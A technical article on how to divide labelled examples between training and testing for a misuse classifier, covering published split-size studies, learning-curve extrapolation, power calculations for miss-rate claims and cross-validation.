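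The best size for a validation set depends on whether the developer wants accurate predictions or an understanding of how the data was generated. Larsen and Goutte (1999), in *On Optimal Data Split for Generalization Estimation and Model Selection*, generated sequences in which each value depended on the previous ten, and used validation examples to choose how many previous values a model should use. They repeated this on 10,000 sequences for each of several lengths between 50 and 400. Small validation sets led to better predictions because they left more data for training, but the chosen models often looked too far back. Large validation sets led to simpler models that predicted worse. A scientist who wants to know how the sequence works may still prefer a large validation set, but someone building a misuse classifier only needs good predictions.

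These results help the developer divide examples between training and validation after setting aside the test set, but none of them gives a size for it.

### Measuring the error accurately

Larsen and Goutte also asked how much of the pool to hold out as a test set. They wanted the measured error to be as close as possible to the lowest error that a model of the given type could reach with unlimited data. In their simplest example, the model estimates the mean of some normally distributed numbers and uses it to predict new ones. If the numbers have variance 1, the average squared gap between the measured error and the lowest possible error is

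2/m + 4/(nm) + 3/n²,

where n is again the number of training examples and m the number of test examples.

The first term comes from chance variation in the test set, and the last from error in the estimated mean. The middle term is small. Doubling the training set cuts the last term to a quarter, while doubling the test set only halves the first. In a large pool, the last term soon becomes negligible as the training set grows, and nearly every further example should go to the test set. The best training set size grows only as the two-thirds power of the pool size, from about 135 examples out of 1,000 to about 14,000 out of a million, so the best test fraction tends to 1 as the pool grows.

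This argument for large test sets depends on the choice of target. Suppose the best achievable miss rate is 8% and the trained classifier's miss rate is 10%. A test with unlimited examples would give 10%. Under Larsen and Goutte's criterion, that estimate is off by two percentage points, because the criterion counts the classifier's excess error as bias. But 10% is the correct figure for a developer about to deploy that classifier. A proper test set gives an unbiased estimate of a fixed classifier's error, and the only uncertainty is the sampling variance, e(1 − e)/m.

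The criterion penalises a worse classifier by the square of its excess error, so an excess of one percentage point, or 0.01, adds only 0.0001. But a miss rate one point higher lets through one more of every hundred harmful requests. A developer who cares about that won't want to train on 1.4% of a million examples just because the squared error is small.

If excess error is left out of the criterion, there is almost no reason to use examples for training. More test examples make the estimate more precise, so the developer would hold out as many as possible, whatever the size of the pool. The accuracy of the estimate therefore can't determine the split by itself. Before training, the developer also has to decide how much a better classifier matters. Once the classifier is fixed, all the remaining examples can be used for testing.

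Dubbs applied the same kind of criterion to linear regression with normally distributed inputs, comparing the measured error with the noise that no model could predict. With k inputs, the best training set size again grows as the two-thirds power of the pool, and for very large pools it is close to the cube root of (k² + 2k)N². With ten inputs, this approximation isn't within 1% of the exact answer until the pool reaches about 27 million examples. For smaller pools, Dubbs solves an equation that needs only N and k, so the developer doesn't have to know the noise level. Dubbs calls the criterion "integrity" and considers it the right one for judging how far a business should rely on a model, although the business bears the model's whole error, including the part that more training data would have removed.

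Afendras and Markatou minimise only the variance of the measured error, leaving out bias because earlier work had shown how to correct for it without changing the variance much. They conclude that half the pool should be used for training, whatever the distribution of the data, for a broad class of error measures. They proved this for models that predict with a simple mean and for linear regression with squared error, and found the same result numerically for a classifier based on logistic regression.

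They found that half was the best training share because they considered only splits that use at least half of the pool for training. For a mean estimated from 100 normally distributed numbers, the variance would keep falling until only about 24 of them were left for training, so within the allowed range it is lowest at half. They also constructed an error measure for which the best training share varied from 50% to 89% depending on the data, so half isn't always best.

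Their figures for how much the usual ratios increase the variance are more useful. With a single split, training on 75% of the pool gives a variance about 1.9 times as high as training on half. At 80% it is about 2.3 times as high, and at 90% about five times. Most of the increase comes from the smaller test set. In an example with 24 data points, they averaged the results of ten random splits, which reduced the increases for the same three ratios to 17.3%, 24.4% and 88.6%. Those smaller increases apply to an average over ten different trained models, so a developer who trains one classifier and tests it once faces the larger ones.

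Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, chose a more practical target. They worked on classifiers that use the activity of thousands of genes to tell one kind of tumour from another. Researchers in that field often test a classifier and then refit it on the whole pool, so Dobbin and Simon wanted the test result to be close to the accuracy of the refitted classifier. They divided the average squared error of the estimate into three parts:

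- the variation in true accuracy between classifiers trained on different sets of n examples;
- the sampling variance from testing on only N − n examples;
- the square of the bias that arises because the tested classifier learned from n examples and the refitted one from N.

The simulations used pools of 50, 100 and 200 cases and varied how many genes carried information and how much they carried. The first part of the error was usually small. Bias dominated when the training set was small, and sampling variance usually dominated when the test set was very small.

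The best split depended strongly on how hard the problem was. In one set of simulations with 200 cases, a single gene carried all the information. When its signal was so weak that a classifier trained on all 200 cases reached only 52% accuracy, the best training set had 10 cases, because there was almost nothing to learn. When a stronger signal raised that accuracy to 69%, the best training set had 150 cases. At 84%, it had 80, because fewer cases were enough to learn the difference between the classes.

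The best training share tended to lie between 40% and 80% across the conditions the researchers studied. Training on two thirds of the pool was close to the best choice when the pool had at least 100 cases and the refitted classifier's accuracy was above 85%. For other situations, the researchers recommend estimating the best split from the data by randomly dividing the pool 1,000 times at each of many training sizes and seeing how the error changes.

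The two-thirds rule ranged from almost perfect to rather poor on real data. For 240 lymphoma patients, the best split was 150 for training and 90 for testing, and training on two thirds instead added only 0.001 to the root mean squared error of the accuracy estimate. For 131 brain tumours, accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training cases. The best split used 31% of the cases for training, and the two-thirds rule added 0.022 to the same error.

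Of the papers that aim at an accurate estimate, Dobbin and Simon's is closest to what many developers do, but it differs from a safety test in important ways. Dobbin and Simon measured overall accuracy, and in their simulations neither class was more than twice as common as the other. They say that a ratio of 90 to 10 raises problems they did not address, and harmful examples may be even scarcer than that in a misuse pool. Their criterion also treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If refitting improves the classifier, its miss rate will be lower than the test suggested, but a safety claim can tolerate an overestimated miss rate much more easily than an underestimated one.

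In Dobbin and Simon's smallest pools, the best split left too few test cases to measure accuracy precisely. With 50 cases, it was typically 40 for training and 10 for testing. They consider this inadequate for anything but exploratory work, because even ten correct answers out of ten give a 95% interval of 69% to 100% for the accuracy. For pools of this size, they advise reusing the data through resampling instead of splitting it once.

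### Combining quality and certainty

Joseph's criterion gives credit both for a good model and for a stable measurement. It squares the average measured error and adds the variance. In linear regression with p weights and noise of variance 1, the average measured error is about 1 + p/n and its variance is about 2/m. For a large pool, the criterion is therefore approximately

1 + 2p/n + 2/m,

and it is lowest when the ratio of training to test examples is √p to 1.

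These formulas show why the three papers give different answers for ten weights and 1,000 examples. Dubbs subtracts the noise before squaring, so the penalty for a small training set is about (p² + 2p)/n² instead of 2p/n. That penalty shrinks much faster as the pool grows, so more examples are left for the test. Afendras and Markatou keep only the variance, so the best split lies at the edge of the range they allow.

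Joseph's rule gives a test fraction of 50% for a regression with one weight, 20% for 16 weights and 10% for 81. The common 80/20 split is therefore optimal under this rule when the regression has 16 weights. If the developer also needs a validation set, Joseph applies the same ratio again to the training portion. With 16 weights, this leaves 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

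The developer has to know p to use the rule. Joseph suggests estimating it by fitting a large regression to the whole pool and using a standard selection method to decide which terms to keep. For a dataset on the strength of concrete, this left 41 terms, which gave a test fraction of 13.5%. Joseph rounded this down to 10% because the true relationship was probably more complicated. Four kinds of model then had lower errors with a 90/10 split than with a 50/50 split. The best model was the same under both splits, but the second-best model differed.

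It is unclear what p should be for a language model with billions of parameters. Joseph argues that regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, makes the effective number much smaller, but acknowledges that the theory doesn't cover an effective number of parameters. The rule also depends on giving the variance a weight of one. A weight of four would raise the test fraction for a model with 16 parameters from 20% to 33%. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the pool. With 16 parameters, a developer with 100 examples would test on 20 and one with 100,000 would test on 20,000, although both need 59 harmful examples without a miss to claim a miss rate of at most 5%.

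McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, replace the fixed formula with a calculation for each dataset. They borrow from finance the idea of weighing an average return against its variance. Let E be the model's average squared error after subtracting σ², the noise that no model could predict. If the errors are symmetric, the variance of the estimate of E is at most about 4σ²E/m, and they choose the test size that minimises

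E + 4σ²E/m.

A larger m reduces the second term but leaves fewer examples for training, which increases E. To find out how much E increases, they measure the error when holding out one example at a time, a fifth of the pool, and half of the pool, and draw a curve through the results.

They tried this on a dataset of 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish, where the task is to predict age from physical measurements. Holding out half the pool instead of single examples raised a linear model's error by only 0.4%, but raised that of a random forest, a more flexible model, by 9%. The linear model can therefore spare more examples for testing. Its best test size was 221, 473 or 951, depending on whether σ² was assumed to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1, compared with 143, 260 or 450 for the random forest.

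The noise level changes the linear model's test fraction from 5% to 23%, but the developer can't estimate that level from the data without further assumptions. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend trying a range of values and reporting whether the answer changes. They argue that anyone who uses 80/20 is implicitly assuming some noise level. This holds only if one accepts their criterion, which adds an error to a variance measured in different units. The result depends on the outcome's scale, so they advise standardising the outcome before interpreting σ².

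For asymmetric errors, which include those of a yes-or-no outcome such as harmful or benign, their bound on the variance has a constant of 16 instead of 4. This makes the penalty for a small test set four times as large, so the recommended test set grows. The larger constant looks unnecessarily cautious. If the errors are independent and average zero, the variance of their weighted sum is the sum of the variances of the weighted terms, even if the errors are asymmetric, so the constant of 4 should still hold.

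A more serious problem for safety testing is that the rule recommends a small test set when noise is low. The noise term σ² is close to zero if experts agree on nearly every label and the text almost fully determines whether a request is harmful. But a developer with such clean data is likely to want to claim a very low miss rate, which requires a large test set. The rule also concerns squared error in predicted values, not the number of harmful examples that score below a threshold.

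Conformal prediction involves a similar choice. It puts an interval around a model's prediction that is guaranteed to contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer trains the model on one part of the pool and measures its errors on another part, the calibration set, to decide how wide the intervals must be. More training data improves the predictions but leaves less data for setting the width reliably. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, look for the split that gives the shortest intervals.

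The guarantee holds for any split. With v calibration examples, a symmetric interval contains the true value with an average probability that is at least the target and at most 1/(v + 1) above it. For a target of 95%, that probability is between 95% and 100% with 19 calibration examples, and between 95% and 95.1% with 999. Das and colleagues can therefore focus on the length of the interval. They derive separate results for linear regression, more flexible regression methods and neural networks, and give a procedure for estimating the best split from subsamples of the data.

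A calibration set works much like the benign validation examples used to set a misuse classifier's threshold. The corresponding problem would be to divide the benign examples between training and threshold-setting so that the classifier misses as little harm as possible at a fixed false-alarm rate. Das and colleagues study predictions of numbers, so their ratios don't carry over directly. Their guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an interval width set from any one of them may fall short of its target coverage, just as a threshold set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores may exceed its target false-alarm rate.

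### The answers side by side

In the table, p is the number of parameters or weights. "Validation" and "test" refer to what the held-out examples are used for, even if a paper uses a different term.

| Study | What the split optimises | Main assumptions | Best split | Fit to a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Error of the chosen model | Choice among models of increasing size | About 10% for validation in the experiments | Helps divide what is left after removing the test set |
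| Amari and colleagues | Error after early stopping | Large pool; network can represent the true relationship | 1/√(2p) for validation | Same as for Kearns |
| Larsen and Goutte; Dubbs | Closeness of measured error to the lowest achievable error | Estimated mean or linear regression, normal noise | Test fraction tends to 100% | Poor, because the classifier's excess error counts as bias |
| Afendras and Markatou | Variance of measured error | At least half the pool for training | 50% for testing | Shows the cost of a small test set but ignores the classifier's quality |
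| Dobbin and Simon | Closeness of measured accuracy to that of the refitted classifier | 50 to 200 cases; classes no more uneven than 2 to 1 | Usually 40–80% for training | Partial, for developers who refit; covers overall accuracy, not the miss rate |
| Joseph | Squared average error plus variance | Linear regression, large pool | √p to 1, training to test | Ignores the error rate to be claimed |
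| McAlinn and Takanashi | Error above the noise, plus variance | An assumed noise level | Mostly 5–25% for testing | Can recommend a small test set when the claim needs a large one |
| Das and colleagues | Length of prediction intervals | Regression | Depends on the type of model | Related to setting a threshold, not to testing it |

### When 80/20 is good enough

In several of these papers the optimum is flat, meaning that a wide range of splits does almost as well as the best one. Kearns found this for simple targets, and Larsen and Goutte found that their curves became flatter as the pool grew. In some of Dobbin and Simon's simulations with 200 cases, any training set of 30 to 190 cases was practically as good as any other. This is probably why conventions such as 80/20 have survived with little theory to support them.

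The optimum is flat for two reasons. Near the best split, the harm from training on fewer examples is almost balanced by the benefit of a larger test set, and both effects are often small compared with the part of the error that no split can change. In Joseph's formula with 16 weights and 1,000 examples, the criterion is 1.050 for an 80/20 split, 1.056 for 90/10 and 1.068 for 50/50. Noise contributes 1 to each figure, so choosing among these splits changes the total by less than 2%.

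A 50/50 split leaves five times as many test examples as a 90/10 split. If all 1,000 examples were harmful and the classifier missed none of those held out, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.6% with 500 test examples and 3% with 100. The combined criterion hardly changes between these splits because it adds the classifier's quality to the precision of the test. The upper bound depends only on the test and, by the rule of three, is about 3 divided by the number of test examples, so it keeps falling as the test set grows.

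The split ratio can also affect the conclusions researchers draw from a model they have chosen. McAlinn and Takanashi analysed mutations in tumours to infer which biological processes had caused them. The prediction error was almost the same whether they held out half the data at a time or a fifth, but three processes counted as reliably present only when they held out a fifth.

A conventional split ratio such as 80/20 is tolerable when the pool is so large that any reasonable ratio leaves enough examples for both training and testing. With 100,000 harmful examples, an 80/20 split leaves 20,000 for testing, which is enough to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 0.1% even if the classifier misses several of them. Training on 80,000 examples instead of 90,000 will rarely make much difference. A conventional ratio is also fine for a rough comparison between designs when nobody will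 quote the error rate.

A split ratio fails when it leaves either part too small. If the target is complex and the classifier is still improving quickly with more data, as in Kearns's problem with 500 segments, a large hold-out can ruin the classifier. If harmful examples are scarce, a small hold-out can make the test worthless. With 100 harmful examples, an 80/20 split leaves 20 for testing, and catching all 20 shows only that the miss rate is at most 14%, with 95% confidence.

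## Choosing the sizes for a safety claim

None of the published ratios starts from the error rate that a developer wants to claim. A developer who does start there can choose the sizes in five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Compute the smallest test set that could support it.
3. Estimate the learning curve, which is the classifier's true error as a function of the number of training examples.
4. Compare several splits, using the learning curve to predict the error and the test size to predict the margin of uncertainty.
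5. Fix the split before looking at any test result.

### From the claim to the smallest test set

A safety claim needs an error rate, a confidence level, a threshold and a description of the traffic it covers. The miss rates below are for a developer who keeps the false-alarm rate at a fixed target and resets the threshold for each new version of the classifier.

The best split depends on what the developer needs to claim. Some developers want to publish the lowest upper bound on the miss rate that their pool can support. Others have to show that the miss rate is below a limit set by a regulator or by company policy, such as 5%, and gain nothing from a bound far below it.

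Even if the classifier misses nothing, a test needs at least 59 harmful examples to support a claim that the miss rate is at most 5%, and 299 for a claim of 1%. Comparing these minimums with the size of the pool takes a minute and sometimes shows that no split will work. A developer with 40 harmful examples who tested on all of them and found no misses could claim only a miss rate of at most 7.2%, so no split of that pool can support a claim of 5%. A pool of 59 is also too small, because the classifier needs some of the examples for training and will probably miss something in the test.

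### Fitting the learning curve

Researchers often describe a learning curve with the formula

e(n) = e0 + a·n^(−b),

where n is the number of training examples. The floor, e0, is the error that would remain with unlimited training data. The other two constants describe the excess above the floor: a sets its size and b how fast it shrinks. If b is 1, the excess halves whenever the training set doubles. If b is 1/2, halving it takes four times as many examples.

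Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, give a procedure for fitting this formula to a small dataset. At each of ten training sizes, they split the data at random 50 times, train a classifier on one part of each split and test it on the rest. They then fit one curve to the average error rates and two more to the 25th and 75th percentiles, which roughly show how much a single classifier's error rate may differ from the average.

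Very small training sets can produce classifiers that are no better than chance, and including their results would distort the curve. Mukherjee and colleagues detect these classifiers by shuffling the training labels and retraining. They keep a training size only if fewer than 5% of the classifiers trained on shuffled labels do better than the average of those trained on the real labels.

Suppose a pilot study gives miss rates of 17.0%, 12.6%, 9.5% and 7.3% with 100, 200, 400 and 800 training examples. To fit the curve, the developer guesses a floor, subtracts it from each rate and checks whether the remainders shrink by the same factor with every doubling. With a floor of zero, the factors are 1.35, 1.33 and 1.30, so the improvement is slowing down. With a floor of 2%, the remainders are 15.0, 10.6, 7.5 and 5.3, and the factor is 1.41 every time. Since 1.41 is the square root of 2, b is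 1/2, and a is 0.15 × √100 = 1.5. Software tries many floors, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the remainders for each one, and keeps the floor with the best fit.

Real measurements are noisier than these, and their variance differs from point to point, but an ordinary straight-line fit treats all points as equally reliable. Kadie (1995), in *Seer*, argues that ordinary linear regression is unsuitable for learning curves and instead picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, add that fitting the logarithms of the rates doesn't minimise the error in the rates themselves. They also recommend retuning the classifier at each training size, because the best settings for 100 examples may be poor for 1,000.

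The pilot study must not use any examples from the eventual test set. If every split under consideration puts at least half the pool in the training set, the developer can draw half the pool at random and use only that half for the pilot. The other half stays unused until the developer has chosen the sizes.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

A curve with no floor, e(n) = 1.10·n^(−0.406), also fits the pilot rates above. At the four pilot sizes, it is within 0.2 percentage points of the curve with a 2% floor. A pilot test on 200 examples measures a 10% miss rate with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two curves. Repeating the splits is of limited help because they reuse the same examples.

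The two curves predict similar miss rates with 1,450 training examples (5.9% and 5.7%) but very different ones with 100,000 (2.5% and 1.0%). A pilot study can therefore be good enough for deciding how to divide an existing pool but a poor guide to the miss rate a much larger pool would achieve.

Some extrapolations have been accurate. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wanted to know whether a new neural network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training on 60,000 images. From three measurements on smaller training sets, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the older network. When they ran the full training, the result was close to the prediction. In one of Kadie's examples, the fitted curve predicted 78.8% accuracy with 218 training examples, and the measured accuracy was very close.

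*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted similar curves to classifiers of chest X-rays. The steepness of the curve at about 50 training examples correlated strongly with the classifier's final performance. This helps in deciding which problems deserve more labels, but the predicted error for any one classifier can still be wrong by more than is acceptable for a safety claim.

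Viering and Loog found no formula that fits every learning curve. Some classifiers get worse over a range of training sizes before improving again. A flexible curve can also overfit the pilot measurements, so they advise leaving some out of the fit and checking the curve against them. The measurements at the largest training sizes are the most useful to leave out, since the developer wants to predict performance at still larger sizes. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), which concerns motion sensors, tests how early a curve becomes reliable by fitting it to the first two of ten measurements, then the first three, and so on.

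A very small pool may not show a learning curve clearly enough to fit. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers to recognise types of blood and tumour cell from 5 to 25 examples of each. The classifiers worked acceptably, but when the test sets were equally small, random error could hide the learning curve completely. They concluded that testing a good but imperfect classifier usually takes 75 to 100 examples. That may be enough for laboratory research, but five misses in 100 give an upper bound of 10.2% on the miss rate, which may be too high for a safety claim.

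### What recent safety classifiers gained from more data

Recent safety classifiers stop improving at very different training-set sizes, if they stop at all, so another classifier's learning curve may be a poor guide for a developer without a pilot study.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used as few as one to ten positive examples to train probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They also had a language model write extra spam examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

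Tyagi and Heimersheim kept no positive examples for validation in their main experiments, reasoning that a developer with only a handful couldn't spare any. They tested on a separate set, half of it positive, which such a developer wouldn't have. Their results show that ten examples are sometimes enough to train a useful probe, but a developer with only those ten couldn't prove that the probe was useful.

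In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) started with probes trained on synthetic conversations. Adding 32 training examples of the same kind as the test data improved the probes noticeably, and further examples helped less and less. A probe that simply averaged over the text did best with small training sets, but two designs that were more flexible did better with larger ones. A developer who picks a design using a small pilot study may therefore pick the wrong one for the full pool.

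*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a harmfulness classifier that improved steeply up to a few thousand training examples and hardly at all after that. But Sharma and colleagues found that larger training sets substantially increased the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, and Alfano and colleagues' monitor was still improving at about a million labelled pieces of conversation.

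Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. The curve that flattened after a few thousand examples shows AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random benign one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. It can stay nearly flat while the miss rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate is still falling, so a developer should fit the curve to the error rate used in the safety claim.

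Some existing splits look unbalanced. Kramár and colleagues used 41 examples of attacks spread over several turns of conversation for training and 320 for testing. Their selected probe missed 26% of these attacks, compared with 9% of short ones. With 320 test examples, the margin of error on the 26% is only about 4 points, so the miss rate is a much bigger problem than the uncertainty about it. More training examples of this kind might have lowered the miss rate, although these attacks may also be harder to detect.

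### An illustration with 2,000 harmful examples

Take an invented pool of 2,000 harmful examples and suppose that the pilot study gave the curve with the 2% floor:

e(n) = 0.02 + 1.5/√n.

The developer has already set aside whatever is needed for validation, so the 2,000 only have to cover training and testing. With N examples in total and m in the test set, the expected upper bound on the miss rate is roughly

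e + 1.645·√(e(1 − e)/m),

where e is the true miss rate after training on the other N − m examples. The second term is the margin.

| Test examples | Training examples | True miss rate | Margin (points) | Expected upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 5.5% | 2.7 | 8.2% |
| 400 | 1,600 | 5.8% | 1.9 | 7.7% |
| 600 | 1,400 | 6.0% | 1.6 | 7.6% |
| 800 | 1,200 | 6.3% | 1.4 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 1.3 | 8.0% |

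The expected bound is lowest, at just under 7.6%, with a test set of about 550 examples, or 27% of the pool. Any test set between about 370 and 750 gives a bound within 0.1 points of that minimum, so an 80/20 or a 70/30 split would be fine. A 90/10 split would raise the bound by 0.6 points from the minimum.

A developer who cared only about the true miss rate would choose the smallest test set in the table. Holding out 550 examples instead of 200 raises the true miss rate from 5.5% to 5.9%, so the classifier lets through about 40 more of every 10,000 harmful requests, but the developer can make a stronger claim about the classifier. The better choice depends on what people will do with the claim.

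The formula uses the normal approximation, which is accurate enough for planning but not for the published figure. The exact bound would be about 0.3 percentage points higher with 550 test examples and 0.8 higher with 200, so very small test sets are slightly worse than they appear under the formula. The bound from any single test will also differ from the expected one. With 550 test examples, the approximate bound will be between 6.4% and 8.7% about two-thirds of the time.

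Uncertainty about the learning curve hardly affects the choice of split. If the curve without a floor is correct, the best test size is about 490 examples instead of 550.

### A formula for the best size

The best size can also be found without a table. Moving one example from training to testing raises the true error by |e′(N − m)|, the steepness of the learning curve at the current training size. It also shrinks the margin by about z·√(e(1 − e)) / (2m^(3/2)), where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. At the best split these two effects are equal, and solving for m gives

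m = [z·√(e(1 − e)) / (2|e′(N − m)|)]^(2/3).

Since m appears on both sides of the formula, the developer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle. For the illustrative pool, a guess of 400 leads to 644, then 555, then 588, and eventually about 580. This is slightly above the true optimum of about 550 because the formula ignores the fact that a less accurate classifier also has a wider margin. The difference in the expected bound is less than 0.01 points.

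The formula also shows how the best test fraction changes with the size of the pool. For the standard learning curve, |e′(n)| is a·b·n^(−b−1). If e0 is above zero, e(1 − e) is nearly constant in a large pool, so the best m is proportional to n^(2(1+b)/3).

- If b is 1/2, the exponent is 1. The test set grows in proportion to the training set, so the test fraction settles at a constant. For the illustrative curve it is about 22%.
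- If b is smaller than 1/2, the exponent is below 1 and the test fraction shrinks as the pool grows. With b at 1/4, it falls by about a third each time a large pool becomes ten times larger.
- If b is larger than 1/2, the test fraction grows towards 100%. With b at 1, the training set grows only as the three-quarters power of the pool.

The margin always shrinks as one over the square root of the test size. When b is 1/2, the excess error shrinks at the same rate, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other. When b is smaller, the excess error shrinks more slowly than the margin, so most of any extra data should go to training.

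Cortes and colleagues cite theoretical work that puts b between 1/2 and 1 for large networks, and their own measurements were consistent with this. They found smaller values of b for harder tasks. If misuse detection is like the problems they studied, the best test fraction should stay constant or rise as the pool grows. But if the floor is zero, the margin shrinks along with the error, and the best test fraction falls as the pool grows for any b below 1.

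### Fixing the split

After choosing the sizes, the developer draws the test set at random and writes down the plan. Trying several splits and publishing the best result would invalidate the confidence level. With five independent test sets and five equally good classifiers, the lowest of the five bounds would be too low up to 23% of the time instead of 5%. Splits of one pool share examples, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

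When experts have little time for labelling, it is easy to end up with test examples that weren't chosen at random. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) discusses ecology projects whose experts can label only a few of their recordings and photographs. Many such projects use active learning, which sends experts the examples expected to improve the current model most, often those it is least sure about. These examples are good for training but harder than typical ones, so error rates measured on them are too high, and thresholds chosen on them don't work on ordinary data. McEwen and colleagues recommend a separate budget for validation labels. A developer who uses a classifier to decide which conversations experts review should first draw the test examples at random.

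### When there is a bar to clear

So far the developer wanted the lowest possible bound. If the classifier has to meet a fixed threshold, the developer needs a power calculation instead. With 80% power, a classifier that is as good as expected passes the test four times in five.

Let p0 be the bar and p1 the true miss rate. The number of harmful test examples needed for 80% power is approximately

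m = [(1.645·√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]².

The denominator matters most. Halving the distance between the true rate and the bar roughly quadruples the test set. For a bar of 5%, the formula gives:

| True miss rate | Harmful test examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 120 |
| 2% | 250 |
| 3% | 630 |
| 4% | 2,700 |

An exact calculation for a true rate of 1% gives 124 examples, with up to two misses allowed.

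Training on more examples can therefore reduce the number needed for testing. Under the illustrative learning curve, a classifier trained on 3,600 examples has a true miss rate of 4.5%, and showing that this is below 5% would take about 11,000 test examples. With 5,600 training examples, the true rate is 4% and the test needs only 2,700, so adding 2,000 training examples reduces the number of test examples needed by more than 8,000.

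Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish a learning curve, which predicts how the error will fall with more training data, from a power calculation, which concerns how precisely a test measures that error. They needed only the learning curve. A developer who must meet a required error rate needs both, because the power calculation uses the true error rate predicted by the learning curve. If that prediction is too optimistic, the test set will be too small, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a somewhat higher rate.

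When the bar is easy to meet, the best test set can be smaller than the one that gives the lowest bound. For the pool of 2,000 and a bar of 10%, the classifier has an 87% chance of passing with a test set of 300, which allows up to 21 misses. The other 1,700 examples can go to training, where they are more useful than they would be for adding unneeded precision to the test.

### When no split is enough

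If the bar is a 5% miss rate, the illustrative pool of 2,000 examples is too small however the developer divides it. Even training on all of them would give a true miss rate of about 5.4%. A classifier whose true miss rate isn't below the bar can pass only by luck, and a 95% test is designed to keep the chance of that below 5%.

One option is to weaken the claim. With a bar of 8%, no split of this pool gives more than about a 60% chance of passing, but with a bar of 9%, a test set of 500 gives an 84% chance. The developer could also lower the confidence level to 90%, which would reduce the lowest expected bound from 7.6% to about 7.2%, but readers are likely to overlook the change. The developer should make either change before running the test. Choosing a bar just above the bound the test produced makes it look as if the classifier met a standard set in advance.

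A developer can also buy more labels, using the learning curve to estimate how many. For an 80% chance of clearing a bar of 8%, the illustrative developer needs about 2,400 harmful examples in total, 400 more than the pool contains. For a bar of 5%, the cheapest plan takes about 8,400, with 5,600 for training and 2,700 for testing. The first estimate requires little extrapolation from the existing data, but the second depends heavily on the fitted floor. *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012) suggests using learning curves to plan studies that collect data in stages. A developer could likewise buy 1,000 labels, refit the curve and then decide whether to buy the rest.

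The quality of the new labels matters as much as their number. In an experiment Kadie describes, a program learning rules for prescribing contact lenses needed 18 examples when an expert had chosen the critical cases, 90 when the examples were correct and representative, and 326 when a quarter of them contained errors. But hand-picked examples are suitable only for training, for the same reason as examples picked by active learning.

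The last option is to use the pool as it is and publish the wide bound. Reporting a miss rate of at most 8%, with 95% confidence, is less impressive than reporting a measured rate of 6% with no margin, but readers can rely on the bound.

### Benign examples

The same steps apply to benign examples and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the developer wants to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.05%, the developer needs about 20,000 benign test examples for 80% power. If it is 0.01%, about 4,700 are enough.

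The learning curve also has to be read differently, because the developer sets the threshold to reach a chosen false-alarm rate. Extra benign training examples therefore mainly lower the miss rate at that threshold. In a spam experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim compared probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with probes trained on the same positives and 1,750 negatives. The additional negatives raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 9.3 percentage points with one to ten positives, but by only 1.5 points with 50 to 150. Spam is an easy problem, and benign security questions that resemble attacks would probably remain useful at higher numbers of positives.

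When more benign training data helps so little, most of the benign pool can go to validation and testing. Kramár and colleagues used 1,206 of their ordinary benign prompts for training, 8,283 for validation and 33,132 for testing. Less than 3% therefore went into training, compared with 58% of their short attack prompts.

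## Getting more from the same labels

A single split uses each labelled example for either training or testing. A developer with too few labels for this can rotate examples between training and testing, retrain after testing, test many versions on the same examples, or choose more carefully which examples experts label. All of these save labels, but most also weaken what the developer can then claim about the classifier's performance.

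### Cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the pool at random into k equal parts, called folds. With 100 harmful examples and ten folds, the developer trains ten classifiers, each on 90 of the examples, and tests each one on the ten it has not seen. The average of the ten miss rates is the cross-validation estimate. Every example has then served in a test, and each classifier has still learned from 90% of the pool. (Related examples have to go in the same fold.)

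Blum, Kalai and Langford proved in *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999) that this estimate is on average at least as close to the truth as a single hold-out the size of one fold. If there are more than two folds, and fewer folds than examples, it is strictly closer on average for almost any learning method. But it can still be more likely than the single hold-out to miss by more than a given margin. Ten flips of a coin, for example, will usually give a better estimate of how often it lands heads than one flip will. But if the true rate is 1%, one flip is off by more than five percentage points only 1% of the time, while ten flips are off by that much nearly 10% of the time, whenever any of them is heads.

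With 100 examples, the theorem compares ten-fold cross-validation with a hold-out of only ten. Blum and colleagues also showed that Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, applies to the cross-validation estimate as if the developer had tested on one fold. If ten-fold cross-validation finds no misses in 100 examples, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most 39%. A separate test set of 100 examples with no misses would lower that limit to 3.0%. The cross-validation estimate is probably much more accurate than the 39% limit implies, but nobody can prove how much more without further assumptions.

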